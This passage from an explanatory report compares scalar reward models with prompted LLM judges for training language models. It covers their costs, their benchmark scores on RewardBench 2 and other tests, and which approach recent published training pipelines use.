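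Even so, a judge is usually cheaper than human labels for a single run. At $10 an hour, the 27-billion-parameter judge costs about $3,740 more per million verdicts than the scalar model. This extra cost would equal the lowest price for 100,000 human comparisons after about 2.7 million verdicts, and the highest price after about 41 million. At $2 an hour, both verdict counts are five times as large.

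Developers who need many more verdicts can have the judge label 100,000 pairs once, for about $420 at $10 an hour, and train a scalar reward model on those labels. The scalar model would cost little to run, but it would reproduce the judge's mistakes and make new ones.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2 and other tests

The best scalar reward model beat every prompted frontier model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 ranking. The table compares its percentage scores with those of two of the frontier models. The last category tests whether a model rates equally correct answers similarly and above wrong ones.

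| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

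The team tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better result, so the prompt format probably doesn't explain the gap. Gemini's lead in mathematics suggests that being able to work through a problem helps a judge there.

Chen and colleagues published a newer comparison in June 2026. The same scalar model still scored 84.1, but prompted judges had almost caught up, and one scored slightly higher.

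| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With a written evaluation procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.0 | 82.9 |

Jia and colleagues' method scored 84.0 with the 27-billion-parameter judge. The top scores are too close to establish a winner, since each is an average over six categories, some with fewer than 200 prompts, and has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The larger judge did worse than the smaller one, but it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token.

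The 2026 table is weak evidence about current frontier models because its only closed judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Both scored about 65. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 in 2025, so the newest closed models would probably score above that, and perhaps above the scalar model.

Results on other tests depend heavily on the task. Chen and colleagues report how well different models ranked answers by how closely they followed instructions. They use Kendall correlation, where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation to it. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.133, compared with 0.411 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash. If there were no ties, Skywork ordered 57% of pairs correctly and Gemini 76%. A scalar reward model that leads a general benchmark can therefore do little better than chance on some tasks.

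Scalar models do better overall at judging long answers. They took most of the top places in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), although judges scored above 90% on mathematical reasoning, where most scalar models reached only about 70%. Judges that write their verdicts also sometimes fail to produce a valid one. On the same benchmark, one 32-billion-parameter judge gave no valid verdict in 46.7% of cases when it had to score answers, and in 23.3% when it had to choose between them.

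There is less evidence on how well judges train policies. Jia and colleagues report consistent gains from replacing a scalar reward model with their judge during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used their judge to train a policy to follow instructions. That policy averaged 45.9 on three tests, against 44.7 for a similar policy trained with an earlier verification method. Both teams tested their own methods, and the second comparison didn't include a policy trained with a scalar reward model.

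### What published pipelines use

The choice between a reward model and a judge matters mostly for tasks that a program can't check. Cohere kept a scalar reward model for Command A in 2025 and also used it to filter training data and evaluate models. That same year, NVIDIA used a 72-billion-parameter reward model for only one stage of Nemotron-Cascade's reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3's main training stages don't use a scalar reward model. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example answers, applied DPO, and then used reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks for some tasks and language-model judges for others. They describe this as extending the verifiable rewards used for their previous model to code and general chat. Their reasoning model improved at every stage.

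NVIDIA moved to a generative judge for Nemotron-Cascade 2 in 2026. DeepSeek went further that year by dropping scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the policy itself grades answers to these tasks against rubrics, and that reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. For tasks that are easy to verify, the team used rules and test cases.

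DeepSeek gives two main reasons for this design. The first is that a judge that can reason needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, while a scalar reward model needs extensive annotation. The second is that using the model's own reasoning makes the scores more robust. These are DeepSeek's own claims, but the second resembles Meta's reason for starting Llama 2's reward model from the chat model. The danger is that the policy and the judge share the same errors. For example, a policy that has learned a false date will, as judge, give full marks to an answer that repeats it.

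The largest closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose little about the rewards they use for their current models. Most published reports come from developers who release their models' weights, so the move towards judges may not be typical of the most widely used systems.

### What a reward model trained on people still offers

Low scoring costs matter most when the developer also needs to score answers after training. For example, a service might generate 16 answers to each of a million requests and pick the best. At $10 per GPU-hour, scoring them would cost about $1,800 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and $62,000 with the 27-billion-parameter judge.

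A developer can also spread the cost of the labels over several uses, because the same reward model can train policies, filter data, pick answers in best-of-n or supply the preferences for online DPO. However, the reward model may not transfer well to a new policy because of the lineage mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. Prompted judges may have a similar problem, but switching to another judge requires no new labels. Using one reward model for both training and evaluation is also risky, because it can't detect its own errors.

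Prompted judges also can't easily capture the preferences of a particular group of people. A hospital could collect comparisons from its own nurses, train a reward model on them and measure how often it predicts the choices of nurses whose comparisons were not used in training. With a prompted judge, the hospital would have to put the nurses' standards into words, and people often can't explain why they prefer one answer to another.

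Developers usually train general language models on human preferences before anyone uses them as judges, which helps to explain why a judge with no special training agrees with people as often as it does. But the hospital can't tell whose preferences those were, and has no reason to assume that they match its nurses'.

Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee a good match to people's preferences either. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, was right on 69.97% of pairs, about the same as a prompted judge with 235 billion parameters (69.77%). The scalar model ranked answers much more consistently, scoring 57.95% on the benchmark's consistency measure against the judge's 16.34%.

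The hospital could therefore start with a prompted judge and test it on a small set of comparisons. If the judge agreed with the nurses on 75% of 2,000 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. That is precise enough to show whether the judge agrees with the nurses much less often than they agree with one another. If it does, a reward model trained on the nurses' choices may be worth the cost.
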